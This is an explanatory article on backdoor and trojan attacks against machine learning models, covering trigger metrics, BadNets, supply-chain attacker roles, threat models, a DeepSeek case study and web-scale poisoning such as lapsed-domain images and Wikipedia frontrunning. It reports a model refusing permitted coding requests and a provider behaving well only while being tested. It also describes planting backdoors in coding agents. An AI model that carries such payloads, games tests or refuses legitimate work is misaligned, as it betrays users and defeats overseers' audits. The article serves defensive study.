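# Backdoor and trojan attacks on machine learning models: threat models across the supply chain and the limits of detection

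## What is a backdoor in a machine learning model?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a machine learning model and that appears only under a chosen condition. Otherwise, the model does what its users expect. The condition is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a date, a topic or a sticker on a road sign. The hidden behaviour is called the payload. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in the 2010s, many of them on image classifiers. They now also study them in language models, including agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run programs or change files.

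Backdoors are hard to find largely because of what a model consists of. In a post announcing a scanner for backdoored language models, Microsoft divides a model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into answers. Programmers write the code, but the weights are produced by training. A program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap.

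A language model is usually trained in more than one round. In pre-training, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or well-written programs. Using the trained model is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the code computes an output from each input.

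A reviewer can check ordinary software line by line for an instruction that should not be there, but a model's weights contain no such lines to read. If training has produced a rule such as "when this name appears, do that", the rule exists only as the combined effect of weights that also produce the model's legitimate behavior.

A software firm might download and run a coding assistant that writes sound code unless a request or a file it reads mentions one company, the fictional Marlowe Freight. When that name appears, the assistant still writes a working program but leaves out the check that a visitor has logged in. The company's name is the trigger, and the missing check is the payload. After the firm delivers the program to Marlowe Freight, the attacker can get into it without logging in.

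A trigger does not have to be a fixed string like this one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces how attacks on text models moved from particular words to a style of writing or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also counts fragments scattered across a conversation, and even the act of fine-tuning the model, as triggers. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the payload, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the original is enough, so "Marlowe" alone might work.

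### Measuring an attack

An attacker wants the payload to appear whenever the trigger does, to stay away otherwise, and to cost the model nothing in ordinary use. Each aim has a number attached. Write *x* for an ordinary input, *T(x)* for the same input with the trigger added, and *f* for the backdoored model. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, define the first two as probabilities:

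- Attack success rate = Pr[ *f(T(x))* = payload ]
- Leakage = Pr[ *f(x)* = payload ]

They call leakage the false-trigger rate. For the third aim, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the model's accuracy on clean test inputs before the attack from its accuracy afterwards. The closer the result is to zero, the less there is for a user to notice.

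Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends the coding assistant 200 requests that name Marlowe Freight, and 190 of the resulting programs lack the login check. The attack success rate is 95%. Another 10,000 requests that do not name the company produce 20 programs with the same omission, so leakage is 0.2%. On a benchmark of 500 programming problems, the original assistant solves 400 (80.0%) and the backdoored one solves 398 (79.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

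Leakage is what is most likely to expose this attacker. Suppose ten out of a million requests name Marlowe Freight. With a 95% success rate and 0.2% leakage, the model would sabotage nine or ten programs for those requests and about 2,000 for customers unconnected to Marlowe, one of whom may eventually ask why. An unaltered model also omits login checks occasionally, so a leakage figure means little without that model's rate for comparison.

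Published attacks have achieved figures similar to the invented ones. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents with 1,000 triggered and 5,000 general-purpose queries in each configuration, and the success rate always exceeded 94%. With a single word as the trigger, leakage was 0.8% to 1.2%. With a combination of two words, it was 0.3% or less, presumably because ordinary requests seldom contain both. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, dropped by less than 1%. Syros and colleagues report success rates of up to 96.2%, and some of their backdoored models outperformed the clean original on standard benchmarks, which would have given a user comparing scores a reason to pick the compromised model.

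### BadNets

*You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. Later researchers usually start from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg noticed that training had become so expensive that many people no longer did it themselves, and asked what a dishonest supplier could do.

They described two situations. In the first, a user specifies a network's structure and supplies the data, and an outside firm trains the network and returns the weights. The user accepts them if the network scores well enough on test images that the firm has never seen. In the second, the user downloads a trained network from a public collection and retrains part of it for a new task. In both cases, the user's main safeguard is an accuracy test, which won't reveal the payload if the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

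Gu and colleagues explain the mechanism by imagining two networks side by side. One performs the intended task and the other detects the trigger, and a final step switches to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. An attacker cannot deliver this design, because the user has fixed the structure and would notice an extra network. The attacker has to find weights that make the single permitted network do both jobs. Poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose, was enough to produce such weights.

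Their main experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added an image of a small sticker to some of the training photographs and relabelled the stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. They did this with three different stickers.

| Sticker | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
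|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked at least once outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoored networks' average results on clean signs look harmless, but all three did worse on speed-limit signs than the network without a backdoor, by twelve points in the case of the bomb trigger. A buyer who had a network without a backdoor for comparison and checked each class separately would have had reason to be suspicious.

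For the download scenario, Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor that made it misread any stickered sign and retrained it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. It scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way (72.7%). On stickered signs it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The backdoor survived because this kind of retraining replaces only the last layers of a network, and the neurons that responded to the sticker were in the earlier layers. When they amplified those neurons before release, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

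### What a backdoor is not

Several other problems also make a model misbehave on particular inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference taxonomy, lists some of them separately. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem often does nothing for another.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has adjusted, often imperceptibly, so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues contrast their yellow square with an attack from the same year, in which other researchers found sticker patterns that would make an unmodified network misread a stop sign. Those researchers were limited to patterns the network was already vulnerable to, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses the sticker and then trains the network to respond to it. Defenders against adversarial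 examples try to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. This may not help against a backdoor because, as Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. A defender against backdoors has to ask where the model came from and what its weights have learned. Some attacks combine both methods, and Abbasi and colleagues describe hybrids that need both a poisoned model and a specially adjusted input.

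In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read during use, and the model itself has not been tampered with. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the executive's assistant strongly recommends one cloud supplier, and the company commits millions to it. In the Marlowe Freight case, the equivalent would be a comment in the company's files telling any AI assistant to skip the login check. Deleting the comment would fix the problem, but switching to a different assistant might not, since the new one could follow the same comment. A backdoor leaves no such comment to delete, but replacing the model with a clean one removes it. Defences against injection try to keep untrusted text from acting as a command. A backdoor trigger can also arrive in a file or web page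 that an agent opens, but a filter that looks for commands would miss it because "Marlowe Freight" is not a command.

Malware inside a model file is an older kind of threat. Some model files can carry executable code, and Microsoft warns in its scanner post that loading such a file can run an attacker's program. Conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence against this threat because they inspect code. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, so the file can pass every malware scan and load safely, and the model can still write programs without login checks for one customer.

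An accidental flaw is the hardest of these to tell apart from a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a good example. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, on 50 coding tasks, with many variations in the stated customer. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure for severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. This would be a poor backdoor, with a success rate of 27.2% and leakage of 19%. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training for political conformity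 had unintentionally taught the model negative associations with certain words.

A model's outputs alone cannot show whether such behaviour is a backdoor, because the definition depends on intent. Intent still affects how a developer responds. If the behaviour is accidental, the developer can retrain the model and test it again without anyone working against the repair. An attacker, however, may have designed the behaviour to survive retraining and chosen a trigger that no tester would try. CrowdStrike found its effect partly because politically sensitive topics were easy to guess.

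### The supply chain

Many parties handle a model before anyone uses it, and they differ in what they know and control. The supply chain begins with data sources, which are the websites, forums and public code collections whose contents end up in training data. Strangers can often contribute to these sources. *AI Integrity* (2026) opens with a fictional attack on them, set in 2028. Intelligence operatives flood public code repositories with poisoned material, which a leading company then uses in its next training run. The resulting coding agent turns malicious when it receives a secret password, and the company takes nine months to find out.

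Next, the dataset builder gathers, filters and sometimes labels the raw material, and could let poisoned examples through or add some. The base-model developer then pre-trains a model on the result and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. A fine-tuner adapts the checkpoint to a purpose such as coding, and passes on either a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the larger model's behaviour. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints at this stage can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. An attacker could also plant a backdoor without training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent.

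Many models then go through a converter, which rewrites the file for different software, or a quantiser, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. Both produce a file that differs from the original, so a byte-for-byte comparison can't show whether someone has tampered with the model. Conversion can also spread a backdoor to other frameworks. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that scripts already existed for converting models from Caffe, a popular framework, to at least six others.

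Most outsiders encounter the machine learning supply chain through model hubs, websites from which people download models and datasets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists hubs, along with package managers, registries and update mechanisms, among the channels through which compromised components spread. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular hub, it held 39 models. They found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file has not changed. Another model's checksum did not match its file. They suspected an innocent oversight, but the model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

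The deployer downloads the model, writes its standing instructions, connects it to tools and runs it on particular hardware. The weights can still change at this stage. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that plant or activate a backdoor by flipping a single bit while the model is in use. The end user comes last and may supply the trigger without knowing it. In the running example, the end user is a programmer at the software firm who opens a new project and types the customer's name.

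## Who are the attacker, the provider and the user in a threat model?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see and do. Claims about backdoors mean little without one. For example, a scanner that finds every backdoor in an experiment by comparing the model with a clean copy may be useless to someone who has no such copy.

Most threat models involve three parties. The attacker plants the backdoor, the provider supplies the model by publishing its weights or running it as a service, and the user relies on the model. One party can have more than one of these roles. A provider can be the attacker, and a user who adapts a model and publishes the result becomes a provider to others.

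### What a threat model has to state

The attacker's goal always includes a payload that appears with the trigger and normal behaviour without it. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), the payload is compliance with harmful requests that the model would ordinarily refuse, so the model has to keep refusing them when the trigger is absent, or a routine safety audit would expose the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds two objectives for an attacker who expects attempts to remove the backdoor. The backdoor should survive those attempts, and if removal does succeed, it should also destroy much of the model's usefulness.

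Attackers also have to choose between reach and concealment. Banerjee, an AI policy researcher, doubts that a backdoor triggered by all American code would get through testing before release, because it would go off so often. An obscure variable name would be a safer trigger, but it would affect only the code that contains it. An attacker who has already broken into some codebases could widen the backdoor's reach by planting the name there.

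A threat model also includes the point of access, and a backdoor usually needs two, one for planting it and one for triggering it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) criticises earlier work for leaving unclear how an attack gets from the first to the second. It gives the example of a company whose AI assistant reads incoming emails and support tickets. The attacker, who supplied the model, sends the company a message with a few sentences in a biblical or poetic style. These activate the backdoor, and the assistant puts the attacker's text into a summary or a draft reply. In the Marlowe Freight case, the attacker sends nothing, because an honest programmer triggers the backdoor by typing the customer's name.

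An attacker may know everything about a system (white-box), only its inputs and outputs (black-box), or something in between. Researchers also use these terms for defenders, so a "white-box threat model" may describe either the attacker's knowledge or the defender's. The attacker's budget covers money, computing power and the number of examples they can plant. Someone who can write directly to the weights may need only a few sample prompts from public datasets, as in *Compiling Activation Steering*, while someone who can only contribute data has to plant enough of it to influence training. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, want threat models to include costs for both attackers and defenders, since attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend, and defenders make a similar calculation.

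Defenders differ at least as much. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* considers a trainer, who holds the training data and controls the training, and a recipient, who has only the finished weights. Both know what sort of payload to look for, which helps considerably, but they don't know the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, assume a defender with much less information. This defender has downloaded a fine-tuned model and can send it inputs and read its outputs, but has no training data, known trigger or reference model (a trusted, unaltered copy for comparison). The paper also assumes that the defender cannot access the weights. That is odd for a downloaded model, since the defender already has the weights, but it fits a customer of a hosted service.

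Finally, a threat model has to name the victim and the parties it assumes are honest. The victim is not always the user. Marlowe Freight, for example, was harmed without ever using the coding assistant. Every threat model also assumes at least one party is honest. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) assumes that the company behind the base model is honest and that the attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the machines that serve them. The danger comes from an adapter that users attach to the base model without a reliable way to check its origin.

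### How NIST and MITRE sort attacks

Two public classifications give these items standard names. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems such as language models, the attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output (an integrity violation), extract private information, or enable misuse that the system's owner has tried to prevent. The attacker's capabilities may include controlling the training data, the model or resources the model reads during use, and sending queries.

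The Marlowe Freight backdoor would be an integrity violation. If its payload revealed customer records, it would be a privacy attack, even if it had the same trigger and was planted the same way. The taxonomy also separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls some training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the weights.

All five properties describe the attack and the system under attack, but not what the defender can see. "Model control" also covers both an employee who alters a file and the company that trained the model, although these attackers leave the user in very different positions.

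*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, follows an attack as it unfolds. Its 16 tactics are the attacker's successive aims, such as getting into a system, staying there and doing damage, and the techniques under each tactic are the means of achieving it. A single backdoor can involve several techniques. *Poison AI Model* covers editing weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. *Publish Poisoned Models* covers uploading the result, whether the attacker built a new model or altered an existing one. The model's arrival in the victim's system falls under *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which notes that an attacker sometimes needs a second kind of access to complete the attack. For a backdoor, that could be a way to deliver the trigger.

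ATLAS also gives its techniques labels such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized", which a security team can use to distinguish laboratory results from real incidents. NIST's categories are more useful for checking whether two papers assume the same attacker.

### The roles an attacker can play

Research papers cast the attacker in five main roles.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Who could notice |
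|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants data | Some of the examples in a dataset | The dataset builder or the trainer, by inspecting the data |
| Malicious fine-tuner | The fine-tuning data and process, and the resulting weights or adapter | Anyone who downloads and examines the result |
| Redistributor | The copy it uploads, with all the files bundled in it | Anyone who compares that copy with the original |
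| Insider, or intruder with write access | Data, checkpoints or running models inside an organisation | Colleagues, from access logs, saved checkpoints and file checks |
| Dishonest provider | The data, the training, the weights and the documentation, and also the machines if it hosts the model | Its own staff, or auditors it lets in; users only from what they receive |

An outsider can freely publish text on the public web, where developers collect most pre-training data. Banerjee calls this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the text gets past the developer's filters, and later training may undo its effect. Some outsiders have more direct ways to reach the training data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), one attacker poses as a data provider and supplies recordings of agents at work. Another has no access to the recordings but tampers with the environment in which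 the developer makes them, so that the developer collects the poisoned examples itself. MITRE's *Data* notes that an attacker can also corrupt labels at the outside firms that companies hire to label private datasets.

A malicious fine-tuner starts from someone else's model and controls everything done to it until publication. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the attacker can choose any base model and fine-tuning method, but cannot stop a user from later modifying the weights or installing a detector. The attacker has to anticipate such measures while building the backdoor.

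An attacker who redistributes someone else's model can succeed with little access. The attacker in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) downloads an honest provider's model, changes its chat template and uploads the package again. The chat template is a bundled file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The attacker doesn't alter the weights or training data, or access the victim's machines, and needs only an account on a model hub and a victim who assumes the package is unmodified.

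Most of the data for later rounds of training is private, so Banerjee argues that poisoning it requires inside access, which also lets the attacker study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Someone with access to the deployment machines could instead swap the finished model for a poisoned one. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record how well each one performs, so they would notice crude damage if they checked, though Banerjee suspects that some are moving too fast to check. A backdoor built to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged might not show up in those performance records, but comparing the running file with the approved one would still reveal the swap.

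An "insider" in this sense may be a stranger who stole a password or found a system that didn't require one. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 container registries (stores of packaged, ready-to-run software) exposed on the internet. Of these, 70% allowed outsiders to write to them, and the company counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. Trend Micro sells protection against such problems, and its figures measure exposure rather than actual break-ins. Still, they support the argument in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) that once attackers have access to a network, ordinary intrusion is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers.

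AI companies have thought more about the theft of model weights than about tampering with them. According to Banerjee, a well-known RAND report set out how to protect weights from theft, but no equivalent framework exists for protecting them from tampering. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a US government programme to fill such gaps, starting with a $250 million pilot. The programme could later include background checks on laboratory and data-centre staff who handle training data, training algorithms or models.

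### Victims who pass the backdoor on

The roles describe a single step in the supply chain, and the victim of one step is often the supplier for the next. One of the attackers in *Malice in Agentland* releases a backdoored base model and relies on the backdoor surviving when a developer fine-tunes the model on clean data. If it survives, anyone who downloads the fine-tuned version gets the backdoor under the developer's name, even though the developer was honest and perhaps careful. Similarly, a doctored chat template affects every application built on the package.

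*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who first supplies a model and later uses the service built on it. The attacker publishes the model along with the code needed to load it. A company downloads both, fine-tunes the model on private data and opens the result to the public as a service. The company controls its own data, training scripts and software frameworks, but it has to run the attacker's code to use the model. Hidden logic in that code prepares the theft during fine-tuning, and the attacker then extracts the secrets by querying the service as an ordinary customer. The company is a victim, but it also exposed the secrets. If they include its clients' data, the clients are harmed too, even though they knew nothing about the choice of model.

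Banerjee suggests that a compromised model could also pass its backdoor to later models by generating poisoned training data for them. The backdoor would then persist after everyone had stopped using the original model. In all these cases, the user needs to know not only whether the supplier is honest, but also where it got its materials and what it did to check them.

### How much access attackers have in practice

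Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues tested some of these assumptions by surveying 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data, and 71.6% said that they could not. A standard backdoor attack also requires the attacker to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of participants allowed third parties both kinds of access.

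That figure is not the share of systems an attacker could backdoor, because a company can fill its dataset with material from the web before closing it to outsiders. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of theirs from public sources. An attacker could also tamper with a third-party model instead of the data. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no such models.

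The survey suggests that academic experiments often assume an attacker can alter an unrealistic share of the training data. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of it. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10.7% of participants drew that proportion of their data from public sources. About 30% used no public data, and up to another 30% drew more than 30% of their data from public sources. The public share is only an upper limit on what an outsider could alter, because no attacker controls all the public material that a company collects. This criticism would not apply to an attack that needs very little poisoned data, and Grosse and colleagues call for more research on such attacks.

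The researchers did not send the survey to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of participants worked for companies based in North America or Europe. The answers are also more than three years old. Coding agents and downloadable language models have become much more common since 2023, so reliance on other people's models has probably grown, while the share of companies that let strangers edit their training data may not have changed much. If so, the survey gives more reason to worry about fine-tuners, redistributors and providers than about direct access to a company's dataset.

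### When the provider is dishonest

With most of the attackers described so far, an honest provider has a clean original, and the user has to find out whether their copy matches it. If the provider is dishonest, the user has no trusted original to compare against. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, the attacker builds the model and has full access to its weights and training process. The user already suspects a backdoor and tries to remove it without waiting for proof.

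A second copy from the official source is no help as a reference model if the provider planted the backdoor before the first release. Both copies contain the backdoor, so a user who compares every weight will find no difference. If the provider began with another company's model, as the builder in *Backdooring Bias* does, that earlier model might serve as a reference. But legitimate fine-tuning changes weights too, so a difference does not by itself reveal a backdoor.

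Similarly, a valid digital signature doesn't protect the user from a malicious provider. It can show that the file came from the provider and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but the provider could have sabotaged the file before signing it.

The user also cannot rely on the provider's account of the training, because a dishonest provider could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. In principle, an outsider could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the randomness in machine learning makes such verification harder. A provider can also run the well-known scanners before release and adjust the backdoor until they find nothing, which many defence papers do not assume an attacker can do. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work on backdoors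 that a user could never detect, and they conclude that guarding against insiders will matter more if such attacks prove practical.

A user who downloads a model can study its weights or hand them to a specialist, but the user of a hosted service can only send queries. The provider sees those queries, so it might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. It could also serve different models to an auditor and a customer, or change models overnight. The provider could produce malicious behaviour without a backdoor in the weights. *Natural Style Triggers* includes a version of its attack in which the malicious behaviour comes from an instruction in the model's configuration, hidden from the company deploying the model. On a hosted service, a few lines of ordinary code could look for a customer's name and have the same effect. Someone who sees only the answers could not tell which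 of these methods was used.

A provider that plants a backdoor risks exposure, because training a large model involves many employees and any of them might reveal it. The payload may also activate during ordinary use and annoy thousands of customers, and discovery could ruin the company. These risks give a commercial provider reasons not to try, though they would weigh less with a provider acting under orders from a government, and they don't give the user a way to check the model for a backdoor.

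### Suspicious behaviour without evidence of intent

CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, published in November 2025, show how hard it is to draw conclusions about a provider from a model's odd behaviour. The researchers ran the full published model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code. A human also graded 85 of the answers and agreed with the grading model 91% of the time on which code was vulnerable.

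Each description received 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate of severe flaws for the Tibetan control system means 68 severely flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the 19% baseline. With so many descriptions, a few gaps of that size could occur by chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than this one example, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

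In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a prompt full of sensitive terms to ask the model for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model built a working site with sign-up forms and password storage, but left the administrator's page open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club also produced flaws, but they were much milder.

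The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

CrowdStrike suspected that this behaviour, though it resembles a trigger and a payload, was an unintended effect of training for political conformity. DeepSeek would have had an ordinary reason for such training, since Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Researchers call the suspected effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in areas the training did not cover.

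The refusals are more likely to be deliberate than the insecure code, but users can see a refusal, and a provider following published rules has little need to hide one. The insecure code is hidden, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it. To establish whether either was deliberate, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to staff or witness testimony.

### A bank and a downloaded coding model

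Suppose a bank wants a model to help write its payment software. On a model hub, it finds one that a small company fine-tuned from a well-known base model, and it plans to run this model on its own servers. The bank fears a backdoor that would make the model leave out the check that the sender owns the account when it works on code for international transfers. The bank's programmers would trigger the backdoor during their normal work, and its customers would lose the money.

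The bank could trust the fine-tuning company and worry only that someone tampered with the file in transit, or it could distrust the company itself.

| | The bank trusts the fine-tuner | The bank distrusts the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who uploads an altered copy | The fine-tuning company, or someone inside it |
| Point of access | The copy on the hub | Fine-tuning data, training and final weights |
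| Knowledge | The published model | The model, its training data and the common scanners |
| Budget | A hub account and some computing power | The company's whole training budget |
| What the bank has | The download, and the fine-tuner's signed original | The download, the base model, and any training data the company releases |
| Reference model | The signed original, which should match exactly | None that should match; the base model differs for legitimate reasons |
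| Trusted parties | Base-model developer, fine-tuner, bank staff | Base-model developer, bank staff |

If the bank trusts the fine-tuner, it can defend itself with little effort. It gets the signature from the company through a separate channel, checks every file in the package against it, including the chat template and settings, and rejects anything that doesn't match. If it needs a smaller version of the model, it makes one itself from the verified files. The bank doesn't have to guess the trigger or understand the weights, because the check detects any change to the files.

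If the bank distrusts the fine-tuner, a perfect match on the same check makes it no safer. The most direct remedy is to get the base model from its developer and fine-tune it in-house on code the bank has reviewed, which removes the fine-tuner from the supply chain. This costs more, and the resulting model may write worse code. If the bank keeps the downloaded model, it can have specialists examine the weights, but it should plan for the possibility that they miss something. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm their outputs can do. For the bank, that could mean having a separate system, written without using the model, confirm who owns the account before any money moves. That system would then block a fraudulent transfer even if the model's code left out the ownership check.

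The bank might later doubt the base-model developer as well. Fine-tuning in-house would no longer remove the attacker, because a backdoor in the base model might survive fine-tuning. The separate ownership check would still work, because it does not depend on who trained the model.

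## What can someone do who controls only part of the pre-training data?

The weakest attacker in the supply chain can only publish text or images. This attacker might have a website, a wiki account or access to a comment box, and can't test the result until the model comes out. In the running example, the attacker would write web pages about Marlowe Freight and hope that a future coding assistant learns from them to leave out the login check.

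For that to work, the pages have to get into the training data, the model has to learn the backdoor from them, and the backdoor has to last through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, so a strong result on one step does not show that the whole attack would work.

### Two routes into a dataset

Early papers on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

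One attack depends on how publishers distribute very large image collections. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from sharing the images, so they release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of those addresses are on domains whose owners later stop paying for them. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and put a different image at an address on the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who download from it see different images. They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections, which is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. The attacker can't change the captions, so they have to look for domains where the images' existing captions suit their purpose.

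Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed domains to see whether anyone still used the lists. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. This attack affected only one picture and had no reusable trigger, but an attacker could plant a backdoor the same way.

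The other route is to poison the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot program went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour and edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. From past edit records, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they acknowledged that limits on editing and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

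Both routes have remedies. Publishers of six image datasets added checksums after Carlini and colleagues warned them, so downloaders can reject any image that has changed. Rejecting changed images also discards many harmless ones, because website owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed-domain attack and found none.

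### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on how much planted text it takes to poison a language model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

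They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag as the trigger and a long run of random tokens as the payload.

The team tested for the backdoor by prompting each model with the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the tag, and comparing the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and the writing was already visibly degraded at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

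In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, regardless of how many poisoned examples each update contains. When they poisoned fine-tuning data, success depended on the number of poisoned examples in a similar way.

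### Counts and percentages

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is that total divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. The table shows this share alongside the number of such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the same dataset, a share that earlier work often assumed.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
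|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

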